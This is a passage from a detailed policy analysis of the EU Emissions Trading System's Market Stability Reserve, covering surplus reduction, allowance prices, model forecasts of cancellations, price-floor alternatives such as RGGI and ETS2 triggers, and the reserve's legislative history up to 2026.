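The July proposal would also slow the use of a larger reserve, because the maximum yearly release would shrink by 4% a year from 2029. Maximum releases from 2035 through 2040 would total about 408 million allowances, and a reserve of 400 million would cover almost all of them. Unless a price spike triggered extra releases, almost none of the additional 300 million would be released before 2041.

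The compromise limit of 700 million allowances therefore guards against a shortage, which the other reforms make less likely, while weakening the cap fairly little. It weakens the cap much less than the Commission's original plan, under which Graichen and colleagues estimate that the reserve would hold about 1,000 million allowances by the end of 2030. Parliament and the Council also agreed to consider lowering the limit gradually as part of the wider reform. If the maximum release shrinks with the market, it makes sense for the limit to shrink too, since otherwise the EU would store allowances that it could not release for decades.

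## Judging whether the rule made allowances scarce again

Perino, Willner and colleagues write in *The EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* that the EU created the reserve to deal with the old surplus and to help the market withstand major shocks. Judging its effect on the surplus means checking whether the number of unused allowances fell, whether the price rose, and whether the reserve caused either change. For shocks, the question is whether prices swung less than they would have without it. Allowance counts and prices are public, but the reserve's effect is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the reserve.

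### What happened to the surplus

The Commission considers it acceptable for firms and traders to hold up to 833 million allowances. They exceeded that limit by 917 million at the start of 2013 and by 190 million at the end of 2025, so about 79% of the excess had gone. Subtracting the missing aviation demand would reduce the remaining excess to about 17 million. The Commission's statement that the reserve has eliminated the historical surplus is therefore nearly right. *Review of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*, written during the pandemic, had already concluded that the reserve was reducing the surplus.

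But the EU removed almost four times the initial excess of 917 million allowances. The European Commission counts an intake of 3.6 billion by the end of 2024, with 2.7 billion from 2019 onwards and 900 million from backloading. The TNAC fell by only about 600 million between the end of 2012 and the end of 2024, so the other 3.0 billion offset new surplus, which averaged 250 million a year.

Carbon Market Watch blames the surplus on a cap that was "fundamentally set too high". That is probably the main reason, but the reserve also creates some of the surplus. When the EU cancels allowances, traders expect higher prices later, which raises today's price. Firms then emit less and save more allowances, so the next count of the surplus is higher than it would have been. *Reviewing the Market Stability Reserve* (Osorio, Tietjen and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as self-reinforcing. A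 large intake can therefore mean that the cap was too loose, that the rule was working, or both.

For the same reason, a large surplus does not show that allowances are plentiful. Firms that expect a severe shortage in the 2030s should hold more of them today.

If the EU had issued all 3.6 billion withdrawn allowances and emissions had been the same, the surplus at the end of 2024 would have been, by a rough calculation, about 4.7 billion, or four years of emissions. In practice it would have been lower, because cheaper allowances would have led firms to emit more. Even so, the reserve clearly kept a very large number of allowances off the market.

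### The price since 2017

Osorio and colleagues give the price ranges up to mid-2021. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A* that the price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, and S&P Global (2026) gives the 2026 figures. The 2023 and 2024 averages are the auction prices given earlier.

| Date | Price of an allowance |
|---|---|
| Until early 2018 | €3 to €9 |
| 2019 and 2020 | mostly €20 to €30 |
| Mid-2021 | €50 to €60 |
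| By the end of 2021 | above €80 |
| 2023, average | €83.60 |
| 2024, average | €64.74 |
| Mid-January 2026 | about €93 |
| March 2026 | about €63 |
| 17 July 2026 | €79.11 |

The tenfold rise came in two steps. The price roughly tripled after the EU reformed the system in 2018, and it tripled again between 2020 and the end of 2021. Most of the first increase came before January 2019, when the EU first withheld allowances under the new rule, so traders were reacting to withdrawals they expected.

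The timing also suggests that cancellation mattered more than storage. When the EU created the reserve in 2015, it was meant only to store allowances. *The Long-Term Impact of the Market Stability Reserve* (Bruninx, Ovaere and Delarue, 2020) notes that the price stayed below €10 until early 2018. It rose sharply once lawmakers had agreed to cancel allowances. This fits the two-period example, in which storage raises the price only to the extent that traders doubt the permits will return. However, the same reform also doubled the intake rate and made the cap fall faster from 2021, by 2.2% a year instead of 1.74%.

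### Why the price rose

Bruninx and colleagues estimated what the 2018 reform should have done to the allowance price, using a model of Europe's power sector and heavy industry that covers 45 years. Power companies decide which plants to run and which to build, industry cuts emissions when allowances become expensive, and everyone can save allowances. All firms know future prices, and none is averse to risk. In the model, an allowance costs €6.80 in 2019 under the law as it stood before 2018 and €27.40 under the reformed law.

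Both figures are close to real prices before and after the reform, so the reform could have caused the whole first step. That still doesn't tell us how much the reserve contributed, because its effect depends on the cap. The model gives these reductions in total emissions over the whole period:

| Change in the law | Reduction (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Faster decline of the cap, without cancellation | 8.3 |
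| Cancellation, without the faster decline | 4.1 |
| Both | 21.3 |

The two changes together achieve a reduction 8.9 billion tonnes larger than the sum of their separate effects. A cap that falls faster makes later allowances scarcer, so firms save more of them, and the EU withdraws and cancels more. Bruninx and colleagues attribute 60% of the reduction to cancellation, but this share depends on which change is counted first, and neither order is more correct. They count the cap first, at 8.3 billion tonnes, and attribute the remaining 13.0 billion to cancellation. If they had counted cancellation first, its share would have been 4.1 billion tonnes, or 19%.

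Osorio and colleagues find a similar interaction in a different model. Raising the annual cap reduction from 2.2% to 2.6% lowers total emissions by 4.6 billion tonnes directly and by another 4.7 billion through extra cancellations. They think the second step in the price was probably due to the EU's decision to aim for a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 instead of 40%. If so, the reserve may have amplified the decision's effect, since traders could expect a tighter cap to bring more cancellations.

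Fuel prices are another possible explanation. When gas becomes expensive, power companies burn more coal, which requires roughly twice as many allowances per megawatt-hour. In *Non-parametric Causal Discovery for EU Allowances Returns Through the Information Imbalance*, Salvagnin, del Tatto and colleagues (2025) tested whether the past values of 34 other series, such as fuel prices, exchange rates and stock indices, helped to predict the return on allowances. Their data covered 2,902 trading days between January 2013 and April 2024. Coal futures and the IBEX 35, Spain's main stock index, helped to predict the return under both a standard linear method and a newer one that allows for more complex relationships.

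This evidence covers daily movements. A law that makes allowances more valuable for decades may move the price on only a few days, so this kind of test could easily miss the effect. Salvagnin and colleagues also acknowledge that their data probably omit common causes that nobody can observe directly, including risk aversion, environmental policy and expectations about future emissions.

Traders may also have started planning further ahead. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, cites Sitarz and colleagues (2024), who found that this change caused part of the price rise. Even if the law stays the same, a trader who looks 15 years ahead instead of two has more reason to pay extra for allowances now because of a shortage in the 2030s. The models with perfect foresight cannot test this explanation, because they assume that traders look far ahead from the start.

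But the reform may itself have led traders to plan further ahead, by convincing them that the EU would keep the cap tight. The European Commission considers the reserve's most notable effect to be the signal it sent of commitment to the carbon market. If that is right, some of the price rise came from what the reform showed about politicians' commitment, and a different reform might have raised prices as much.

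No study can fully separate these causes, because there is only one EU carbon market, the EU changed the cap and the reserve in the same laws in 2018 and 2023, and the price combines traders' beliefs about both. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the reforms together raised the price a great deal and that the reserve was an important part of them.

It is much clearer that the cap now binds firmly, because many emissions cuts that were unprofitable when an allowance cost €5 are profitable at €60 or more. Dwyer cites a London School of Economics analysis which found that the trading system contributed to a 41% reduction in industrial emissions in 2021 to 2023, or around 800 million tonnes a year. That estimate covers the whole system and does not isolate the reserve's share.

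### How much the models expected the EU to cancel

The reform led many economists to forecast how many allowances the EU would eventually cancel. Osorio and colleagues collected 13 of these forecasts, which range from 1.2 billion to 13 billion, and added their own. Their model includes 32 power generation technologies and represents industry with a cost curve for cutting emissions. It runs in five-year steps to 2070, and firms can bank allowances until 2057, when the cap under the old law would have reached zero.

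Two of the studies they list look more closely at how firms behave. Quemin and Trotignon compared firms that plan only a limited number of years ahead, and keep updating their plans, with firms that consider the entire future. Tietjen, Lessmann and Pahle studied risk-averse firms, but their figure here comes from a version without risk aversion and covers only the power sector, because they assume industry gets all its allowances free. At the low end, Perino and Willner (2017) used a simple cost curve for the whole market.

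The table compares these forecasts with the cancellations so far. The "required return" is what firms demand each year for holding an allowance.

| Forecast | Required return | Total cancelled (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Bruninx and colleagues | 10% | 13 |
| Quemin and Trotignon, limited planning horizon | 3% | 10 |
| Tietjen, Lessmann and Pahle | 3% | 7.6 |
| Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl | 5% | 5.5 |
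| Osorio and colleagues, main scenario | 5% | 5.1 |
| Quemin and Trotignon, unlimited horizon | 7% | 5 |
| Perino and Willner | 10% | 1.7 |
| Osorio and colleagues, higher return | 10% | 1.4 |
| **Actual cancellations, 2023 to January 2026** | | **about 3.5** |

Differences in the required return explain much of the spread in the estimates. Firms that demand a higher return save fewer allowances, so the surplus shrinks sooner and the EU has less to withdraw. In the model by Osorio and colleagues, raising the return from 5% to 10% reduces cancellations from 5.1 billion to 1.4 billion allowances. The two results from Quemin and Trotignon differ in both required return and planning horizon, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of short-sightedness alone.

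Bruninx and colleagues get the highest figure despite a required return of 10%, because the last cuts in emissions are extremely expensive in their model and firms save large numbers of allowances to avoid making them. When the researchers replaced their cost estimates with the simple curve that Perino and Willner had used, cancellations dropped from 13 billion to 2.7 billion allowances. With a curve that rises steeply towards the end, cancellations were 10.9 billion. The forecast therefore depends heavily on costs that nobody knew in 2020, such as the cost of making the last steel plant carbon-free in 2050.

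Cancellations also depend on when allowances expire. Osorio and colleagues found that letting firms bank allowances until 2070 doubled cancellations to 10.4 billion. The later date made no difference when firms required a 10% return, because firms that discount the future so heavily care little what an allowance is worth after 2057.

The forecasts cover several decades, so the 3.5 billion allowances cancelled by January 2026 cannot confirm any of them, but they are evidence against the lowest ones. On 1 January 2023, while the limit agreed in 2018 still applied, the EU cancelled 2.5 billion allowances, more than the total in either of the two lowest forecasts.

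Osorio and colleagues did better on the early years. They expected the reserve to peak at 2,853 million allowances in 2022, and it held 3,001 million at the end of that year, although more than half of their figure was backloaded and unallocated allowances already known to be going in. They underestimated the surplus, which in their main scenario fell far enough for withdrawals to pause in 2023 and again in 2025. They also expected 2.8 billion allowances to be cancelled before 2030, but cancellations passed that total in January 2024. Part of the error arose because they assumed the intake rate would return to 12% after 2023, and the EU changed the rules to keep it at 24%.

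The highest forecast, 13 billion cancelled allowances, is now impossible. The EU would have to cancel another 9.5 billion, but under current law it will create only about 8.5 billion from 2026 until the cap reaches zero, and firms need most of those. The forecast is too high partly because the EU cut the cap itself in 2023, so many allowances that the reserve would have cancelled will never exist.

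Bruninx and colleagues argue that a legislature adopting such a rule does not know what total it has chosen, because cancellations range from 5.6 to 17.8 billion allowances depending on assumptions about technology, demand and required returns. They calculate how fast the cap would have to fall to achieve the same reductions without a reserve, which would make the total certain. This is a strong argument for using a tighter cap instead of a reserve if the legislature can agree on one and firms look far ahead. If firms are short-sighted, withdrawing allowances early could still be useful, because it creates scarcity within the period they care about. Quemin (2020), which Osorio and colleagues discuss, found that in this case combining the reserve with a faster cap reduction was more efficient than the faster reduction alone.

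### Whether the rule calmed the price

In its July 2026 proposal, the European Commission concluded that the reserve had softened the price shocks from the pandemic and the energy crisis. The Commission was judging its own policy. In April, its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had complained that a draft of the supporting assessment did not quantify the effects of the carbon price well enough, and the Commission then added more evidence.

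The pandemic provides better evidence for the reserve. The carbon price fell by more than half within months during the 2008 financial crisis, whereas it dropped sharply in March 2020 but soon recovered. Bruninx and Ovaere (2022) simulated the pandemic shock in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices* and found that it should have reduced total emissions but had little effect on prices. Bocklet also modelled the pandemic, in *The Reformed EU ETS in Times of Economic Crises*, and linked its effect on emissions to the reserve and the cancellation of allowances.

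Yet the price might have recovered without the reserve. Osorio and colleagues report that the EU planned to issue 40.1 billion allowances from 2018 onwards. The 162 million tonne fall in emissions in 2020 was only about 0.4% of that total, so traders who looked that far ahead had little reason to sell, even without a reserve. The recession after 2008 lasted longer and changed expectations for many years. The prospect of a stricter climate target also pushed the price up in late 2020.

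The claim about the energy crisis is harder to accept. Based on the surplus for 2021, the EU withheld about 348 million allowances between September 2022 and August 2023, when an allowance cost around €80. The rule depends only on the surplus, so it kept reducing supply while prices were high. To the extent that expensive gas pushed power companies towards coal and increased demand for allowances, the withdrawals raised the price further. They could have steadied the price only by offsetting the fall in demand from factories that cut production during the crisis.

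Whether the rule calms the market depends partly on when a shock occurs, as the earlier two-period example with cancellation shows. There the government issues 100 permits in each period and cancels a quarter of what firms save. The starting price is €10. A fixed supply of 190 permits would lead to the same price, so the two designs are easy to compare when demand falls by 14 tonnes:

| | Price before | Demand falls now | Traders learn that demand will fall later |
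|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply of 190 permits | €10 | €6.50 | €6.50 |
| Supply under the rule | €10 | €7 | €6 |

If demand falls now, the government cancels more permits, which limits the drop in price. But if traders learn that demand will fall later, the government cancels fewer permits, and the price drops further than it would with a fixed supply, an effect known as the green paradox. By the same mechanism, news of a tighter cap in the 2030s increases cancellations, which adds to the price rise.

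Such a rule therefore suits unexpected recessions but works badly when news concerns distant years, as most climate policy news does. Osorio and colleagues cite four earlier studies which suggested that the original reserve, without cancellation, might make prices more volatile, and one that found the opposite. They suspect that the results differ because the studies assumed different kinds of shocks.

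Osorio and colleagues also found a risk in the intake rate. Their simulations for 2024 to 2043 had one year without withdrawals at a rate of 12%, nine at 24% and twelve at 36%. At the higher rates, each large withdrawal pushed the surplus below the threshold, and withdrawals stopped until it recovered. Total cancellations hardly changed. Near the threshold, even a small firm might try to influence the surplus count, for instance by emitting a little more so that the EU withdrew nothing. These swings have not yet occurred in the market, since every count has been above 833 million allowances, and the 2023 revision removed the jump in withdrawals at the threshold that would have made them severe.

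In early 2026 the allowance price fell by about a third, from about €93 in mid-January to about €63 in March. S&P Global links the drop to calls by leaders of large EU economies for major changes to the system. Allianz Trade's *Signal without response EU ETS needs resolve not redesign* also attributes the turbulence to political doubts about the system's long-term design, and contrasts it with earlier swings that began in energy markets. The EU kept withholding about 23 million allowances a month, the amount it had set the previous summer. The rule could not respond because it depends on the previous year's surplus, which does not change when people fear that politicians will loosen the cap.

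The price's reaction to the reform plans depended mainly on how the plans compared with those fears. Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* reported that the April proposal to stop cancelling allowances was milder than some traders had expected. On 17 July the Commission proposed a slower decline of the cap and a lower intake rate, both of which would leave more allowances in the market, but the price at first rose by more than 2%.

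## Using the price instead of the surplus as the trigger

The Market Stability Reserve could not react to the price fall of early 2026 because its formula does not include prices. Most other carbon markets that adjust their supply use the price itself as the trigger. The government sells fewer permits when the price drops below a set level, and more when it rises above a higher one. Bellona's *Benefits of a Long Term Floor Price for UKETS* (2022), which argues that Britain should keep the price floor in its carbon market, counts almost a dozen systems with floors. It identifies no system other than the EU's that manages supply without direct reference to the price.

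### One auction, step by step

The simplest price rule is an auction reserve price, the lowest bid that the government accepts. If the government also sells extra permits when the price rises above a higher level, the two levels form a price collar. A stepped supply schedule adds more levels, each with its own batch of permits.

*Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2022) tests such a schedule in laboratory auctions. In the first auction, the government offers 66 permits and accepts no bid below $5. It sells 16 of them only at $8 or more, and it offers up to ten more if the price would otherwise go above $12.

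Suppose that buyers want four fewer permits for every $1 on the price, and that they all pay the price at which demand matches supply. (Real auctions charge either the lowest winning bid or the highest losing one.) In the laboratory, Holt, Shobe and Huetteman found no significant difference between those two pricing rules. The schedule then gives these results:

| Permits buyers would take for free | Price with a fixed supply of 66 | Price under the schedule | Permits sold under the schedule |
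|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | $0 | $5 | 46 |
| 76 | $2.50 | $6.50 | 50 |
| 86 | $5 | $8 | 54 |
| 106 | $10 | $10 | 66 |
| 122 | $14 | $12 | 74 |
| 136 | $17.50 | $15 | 76 |

In the third row, buyers want only 54 permits at $8, so the government keeps 12 of the 16 and the price stays at $8. When demand is even weaker, the government keeps all 16 and the price falls to $6.50. Economists call the $8 floor soft because the price can fall below it once the government has kept the whole batch. The $12 ceiling is soft in the same way. The $5 floor is hard because the government won't sell permits for less.

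Even a hard floor applies only to the auction. Firms with banked permits can still sell them to each other below the floor price, and the government then sells no new ones until demand pushes the price back up to the floor. California's market price fell below the floor this way in 2016, according to *The Legal and Economic Case for an Auction Reserve Price*, by Fischer, Reins and colleagues. The rule also requires the government to auction a reasonably large number of permits. Economists once dismissed price floors because governments gave permits away and would have had to buy them back to support the price.

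Whether a price floor tightens the cap depends on what happens to the unsold permits. As with the EU's reserve, the government can return them to the market, store them or cancel them.

### What each trigger responds to

A count of unused permits measures only past supply and use, so it can be large while traders expect scarcity, as it was in the EU in 2024. It can also be near its target while the price collapses, if traders stop believing that the future cap will hold. The price reflects these expectations immediately, and a rule based on it changes supply in the same auction, whereas the EU's rule takes 8 to 20 months to do so.

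The choice of trigger matters most for news about distant years. In the earlier two-period example with cancellation, announcing a policy that would remove 14 tonnes of later demand raised total emissions from 190 tonnes to 192. Suppose the government instead offers 190 permits at a reserve price of €9 and cancels any it cannot sell. Without the reserve price, the announcement would push the permit price from €10 to €6.50. At €9, firms buy only 180 permits over both periods, so the government cancels ten and total emissions fall to 180. The result is the same if demand falls in the first period instead. A reserve price of €6 would leave total emissions at 190, because the permit price would fall only to €6.50.

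The weakness of a price trigger is that prices can be wrong. Flachsland, Pahle and colleagues support a price floor for the EU in *Avoid history repeating*, but concede that the price rise after the 2018 reform might have been a bubble. If speculators push the price above a ceiling, the government sells extra permits, and firms can still use them to cover emissions after the bubble bursts. Lawmakers can guard against this by requiring the price to stay high for some time before the trigger acts. Fischer and colleagues describe a safeguard in EU law that applied only if the price stayed above three times its two-year average for more than six months, and even then it only led to a meeting. But a long waiting period brings back the delay that a price trigger is supposed to avoid.

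A government can't tell from a low price alone what caused it, either. The price may be low because cutting emissions has become cheap or because nobody believes the cap will hold. This ambiguity does little harm if the government wants the cap to bind, because a low price weakens the incentive to cut emissions in both cases.

### What the laboratory experiments found

Only one of the experiments described here directly compares the two triggers. In *Price and Quantity “Collars” for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices*, Holt and Shobe (2015) paid participants according to their results and exposed them to random shocks, some to single firms and others to the whole market. One design used a price collar, with a reserve price and a soft ceiling. Another changed how many permits were auctioned according to the stock of unused permits, as the EU planned to do. The price collar increased the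 total economic gain from the market. The surplus rule brought no comparable improvement, and in some versions it did worse than no stabilisation policy.

Holt and Shobe warn against extending this result to other settings. Their experiment also predates the EU's decision to cancel allowances.

A price floor may raise the permit price even when the price is already above the floor. Suppose a permit will be worth either $4 or $16 next year, with equal odds, and traders require no return for waiting. The permit is worth $10 today. If a floor raises the lower outcome to $8, the permit is worth $12 today. Salant, Shobe and Uler (2018), in *The Effects of Nonbinding Price Floors*, report this effect in Holt and Shobe's experiment, where a higher reserve price raised the permit price even though permits were already trading above it. Soft floors may be less dependable. Burtraw and colleagues cite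 an experiment in which soft collars stabilized prices less than hard ones did.

Their own experiment tested whether extra steps improve on a simple collar. They recruited 324 students in 27 groups of 12, and each group went through 30 auctions. The supply shrank from 66 permits to 37, so participants had a reason to save some. Each participant ran four production units that needed one or two permits each, and the product sold for $30 or $40 at random. All groups had the $5 floor and the soft ceiling at $12. Nine groups had only these, nine also had the step at $8, and nine also had a supply that declined smoothly between $8 and $5.

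| | Collar only | Collar and step | Collar and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $7.71 | $8.97 | $8.74 |
| Average price change between auctions | $0.79 | $0.44 | $0.41 |

The step and the slope both cut price swings by nearly half. The slope also made auction revenue 39% less variable, while the step had no significant effect on revenue variability. Output did not differ significantly between the groups. Prices were higher partly because the government cancelled the permits it withheld, which tightened the cap. Participants could not trade with each other, and no group used a surplus rule, so the results do not show that steps would outperform the EU's reserve.

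Friesen, Gangadharan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind your Ps and Qs!*, found a drawback in an experiment modelled on the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in the northeastern United States. The 136 participants were in groups of four, and each group normally bid for four permits. The auctioneer withdrew up to two permits if the price was below $3.33 and added up to two if it was above $6.66. Four other versions of the experiment changed either a trigger price or the normal supply.

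Prices clustered at the triggers in every version. Bidders had a reason to push the price up to the lower trigger, to prevent a withdrawal of permits, and up to the higher one, to release more. Narrowing the collar by lowering the upper trigger to $5 made prices steadier. Widening it by lowering the bottom trigger to $2 made prices less steady but raised the share of possible gains that the auctions achieved from 95.4% to 97.4%. Each auction had only four bidders, so each bidder had far more influence on the price than one of the 43 or so firms in a typical RGGI auction. The participants also could not save or resell permits. The clustering is probably much weaker in a large market, but it is still a reason to choose trigger prices carefully.

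Steadier prices should also encourage investment. In an experiment by Cason, Stranlund and de Vries (2023), participants invested significantly more in cheaper ways to cut emissions when permits had a price floor. Without one, their investments lowered the permit price and so reduced their own reward.

### Three systems that use price triggers

RGGI has had a reserve price since its first auction in 2008, but in the early years it was too low to make the cap demanding. The states had negotiated the cap when natural gas cost nearly $14 per million British thermal units. By 2009 gas cost $3, and power companies were burning it instead of coal. According to Burtraw and colleagues, 11 auctions in a row closed at the reserve price between 2010 and early 2013. The reserve price kept the permit price above zero and kept unsold permits off the market, but companies had built up a large bank of permits.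 The states eventually cancelled the unsold permits and halved the yearly supply, in negotiations that officials described as "painful".

RGGI later added two reserves at higher prices. The Cost Containment Reserve, in use since 2014, releases extra permits when the price is high. The Emissions Containment Reserve, planned in 2017 for use from 2021, withholds permits when the price is low. Friesen and colleagues give the 2021 triggers as $13 and $6, rising by 7% a year to about $18.23 and $8.42 in 2026. If the price fell below the lower trigger in 2021, the states could withhold up to 6.8 million permits that year. That was nearly half of a normal quarterly auction but only 9% of the year's cap, so in a long slump the states would soon reach that limit. The final floor, below which RGGI sells nothing, was $2.38.

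California's price floor gives investors a minimum price to plan with. It rises by 5% a year on top of inflation, as Flachsland and colleagues reported in 2019, so it doubles in real terms in about 14 years. When prices are high, the state sells extra permits from a reserve, and if prices climb further to a set ceiling, it sells permits at that ceiling price.

The EU has a price trigger too, in ETS2, its new carbon market for heating and road fuels, which starts in 2028. If the price passes €45 in 2020 prices, the EU can release 40 million allowances from a separate reserve. The original law provided for 20 million. The European Commission proposed doubling this, and national governments accepted the proposal unamended in February 2026. Parliament agreed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes agreement on key safeguards for the new emissions trading system* (2026).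 If the trigger applies twice within 12 months, the EU releases 80 million. The agreed text describes the measure as a safeguard for the first three years and calls for a review of whether to continue it after 2029.

ETS2 also has a surplus trigger for releases. Under the European Commission's proposed text, the EU releases 100 million allowances minus twice the amount by which the stock exceeds 210 million. At a stock of 240 million it releases 40 million, and at 260 million it releases none. ETS2 has no price floor, so the price trigger can only loosen the cap.

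### Why the EU chose the surplus

The Commission rejected price instruments in its 2012 review. It wrote that an explicit price objective "would alter the very nature of the current EU ETS", which it saw as a way to control quantities. That is a weak argument against an auction reserve price, because the market would still set the price above the floor and the cap would still limit emissions.

The legal worry probably mattered more. The EU can usually adopt environmental laws if 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, vote for them. But Article 192(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires unanimity for provisions "primarily of a fiscal nature". A carbon and energy tax failed in the 1990s because governments could not agree unanimously, and the Commission turned to emissions trading partly to avoid that requirement. According to Fischer and colleagues,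 the Commission's economists feared that a reserve price would count as a tax, which would let a single government veto it. But the Commission never ordered a formal legal analysis.

Fischer and colleagues concluded that a majority vote would be enough. A tax is a compulsory payment for which the payer gets nothing specific in return, whereas nobody has to buy at an auction, and buyers receive an allowance they can resell. In a case about airlines, the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that the trading system was a market-based measure and not a tax or charge. In 2018 it also dismissed Poland's claim that the Market Stability Reserve needed unanimity because it affected the country's choice of energy sources, holding that exceptions to majority voting must be read narrowly.

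They also argue, less convincingly, that a floor would not predictably raise revenue, because governments might sell fewer allowances at the higher price. In the auction above, however, when demand is weak, a fixed supply raises $330 (66 permits at $5) and the schedule raises $432 (54 at $8). A binding floor raises revenue whenever buyers respond only weakly to the price, and Burtraw and colleagues found such a response in a model of the American power sector. The legal case therefore rests on the floor's purpose, which is to cut emissions. Opponents of a floor could also quote the Court's remark in the Polish case that the reserve "does not intervene directly to set the price of allowances".

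ETS2 gives supporters a newer argument. The text agreed in 2026 enlarges a price-triggered release of allowances, and its legal basis is Article 192(1), which allows majority voting. A supply rule evidently does not become a tax just because it refers to the price. A price floor might still face more resistance in court, because it raises what firms pay, while the ETS2 trigger lowers it.

### The case for a floor since the 2018 reform

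Flachsland and colleagues argue that the higher price after 2018 made a floor easier to adopt. Governments could set it below the market price, so it would cost firms little at first and protect investors against a price collapse. A floor also makes public what price politicians consider too low, whereas few people can work out what a surplus of 833 million allowances implies for the price. Flachsland and colleagues suggest adding a reserve price to the existing system and moving unsold allowances into the Market Stability Reserve, where the EU might later cancel them.

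A floor would also make other climate policies more effective. In the American power model, with a fixed cap and a starting price of $20, cheaper renewable energy lowers the permit price to $10.47 without reducing emissions. If electricity demand also falls and gas becomes more expensive, the price drops to $7.20. With a sloped supply curve, the government would sell fewer permits as the price fell, so part of the saving would become a lasting cut in emissions.

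A country can raise its own carbon price without waiting for the EU. Britain, while still a member, charged its power stations a top-up of £18 per tonne over the EU price. But firms in other countries can use the allowances this frees, unless the government that charges the top-up cancels them.

The hardest part of using a price trigger is choosing its level. One French proposal was a floor of €25. If the EU had introduced it in 2020 and raised it by 5% a year, the floor would have been about €34 in 2026, far below the March low of about €63. It would have protected against a return to the prices of 2013, but it would not have withheld any allowances during the political turmoil of 2026. A floor of €70 would have withheld allowances at a time when EU leaders were complaining about energy costs and looking for ways to make allowances cheaper.

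## Keeping the rule from being reopened: the record from 2015 to 2026

A supply rule works without a vote only as long as legislators leave its numbers unchanged. EU legislators have agreed to change the Market Stability Reserve's numbers three times since they created it in 2015, and they are now considering another set of changes.

### What ran without a vote

The Commission has published ten yearly counts of the surplus. The first came too early to trigger anything, but each of the other nine led to withdrawals, the latest running until August 2027. The EU has also cancelled allowances four times. No minister or member of Parliament voted on any of these steps.

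The EU needed two laws and about a year and a half to postpone 900 million allowances through backloading, and Parliament rejected the proposal in its first vote. From 2019 to 2025, the reserve's formula withheld about 2,350 million allowances without a vote. Some of those withdrawals would probably have failed if they had needed one. For example, they continued during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, when ministers probably would not have chosen to make carbon more expensive.

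### What legislators changed

| Agreed | Change | Who wanted it | What prompted it | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Reserve created, to start in 2019; the 900 million backloaded allowances go into it | The Commission; Parliament and a majority of governments wanted it sooner than the Commission had proposed | Surplus of around 2 billion and a low price | Tighter |
| 2018 | Intake rate doubled to 24% for 2019 to 2023; cancellation from 2023 | Parliament and the Council, going beyond the Commission's proposal | The surplus remained and the price was still low | Tighter |
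| 2023 | 24% rate extended to 2030; cancellation above a fixed 400 million | The Commission, then Parliament and the Council | A stricter climate target for 2030, and the coming expiry of the 24% rate | Tighter at first |
| 2026 | Cancellation limit raised to 700 million | The Commission and many governments, under pressure from industry | High energy prices and a feared shortage in the 2030s | Looser |

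Poland led a group of mainly eastern European governments that was large enough to block the 2015 law from starting the reserve before 2021, the date the Commission had proposed. The group lost its blocking power when the Czech Republic and Lithuania changed sides, according to Carbon Pulse's *EU's MSR gets final approval as states look ahead to Phase 4* (2015). Six countries still voted against the law in September 2015. Five of them complained in a joint statement that the early start would "seriously undermine the predictability of the carbon market", and that putting the backloaded allowances into the reserve amounted to cutting the cap for 2013 to 2020. The complaint about the cap had some merit, because those allowances had been due back on the market by 2020.

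Poland then took the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. Besides its argument about unanimity, it claimed that EU leaders had agreed on a 2021 start, and that starting earlier breached legal certainty and the legitimate expectations of those who had relied on that date. The Court rejected every claim, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Its judgment in *Poland v Parliament and Council* came in June 2018, six months before the first withdrawals.

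By then legislators had already rewritten the rule. ICIS's *Post-2020 EU ETS reform completed* (2018) describes the Council's adoption of the reform in February 2018 as the last procedural step. Governments had up to two years to write most of the reform into national law, but the changes to the reserve needed no national legislation, so no single parliament could delay them.

Without a new law, the higher intake rate would have fallen back to 12% after 2023. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) extended the higher rate through 2030. The Commission's July 2026 proposal to return to 12% in 2028 would bring forward a change already due in 2031.

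The fixed limit of 400 million allowances is harder to classify. At first it was stricter than the 2018 rule, which tied the limit to the previous year's auctions. But auctions shrink with the cap, so the 2018 rule would eventually have cancelled far more allowances. Fixing the limit also made the reserve more predictable.

### Selling allowances to replace Russian gas

Legislators can also weaken a supply rule without changing its formula, by using the stored permits for another purpose. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for its REPowerEU energy plan by selling allowances from the reserve. At €80 each, that would have required selling 250 million allowances.

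The reserve was far above its limit at the time, and the EU was due to cancel most of the allowances in it in January 2023. Allowances sold under the plan would otherwise have been cancelled, so the sale would have raised the total that firms could ever emit. It would also have added allowances to the market while the formula was removing others.

Parliament and the Council refused to use the reserve. Under the law they adopted in February 2023, 60% of the money came from allowances set aside for the Innovation Fund, which supports low-carbon projects, and 40% from allowances that governments would otherwise have auctioned between 2027 and 2030. This was the reverse of backloading, because it increased auctions at first and reduced them later without changing the total.

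The allowances sold early then added to the measured surplus. For every 100 million of these allowances that firms and traders still held at the end of 2024, the EU withheld an additional 24 million between September 2025 and August 2026, and it cancelled some of those in January 2026. The formula therefore partly offset the legislators' decision to sell allowances early, without further negotiation.

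Critics of the Commission's plan had worried more about the precedent than about the 250 million allowances. If the EU could sell stored allowances to pay for an energy emergency, it could do the same for other causes later, and traders would have to treat everything in the reserve as possible future supply. The compromise avoided that precedent but set a milder one, because legislators still changed the auction timetable to raise money. Parliament had already wanted to set aside 300 million allowances for an industrial innovation fund in 2015, but the Council rejected the clause, according to Carbon Pulse's *Main takeaways from EU Council's MSR deal*. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to fund industrial projects from 2028 with 400 million allowances, worth an estimated €30 billion, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS* (2026).

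### From April to November 2026

Energy was already expensive in Europe when the Iran war disrupted oil and gas shipments. Carbon costs made up about 11% of the average electricity bill, Energy Connects reported, and some politicians called for the EU to severely weaken the carbon market or suspend it. In March the heads of government asked the Commission for measures to lower energy costs.

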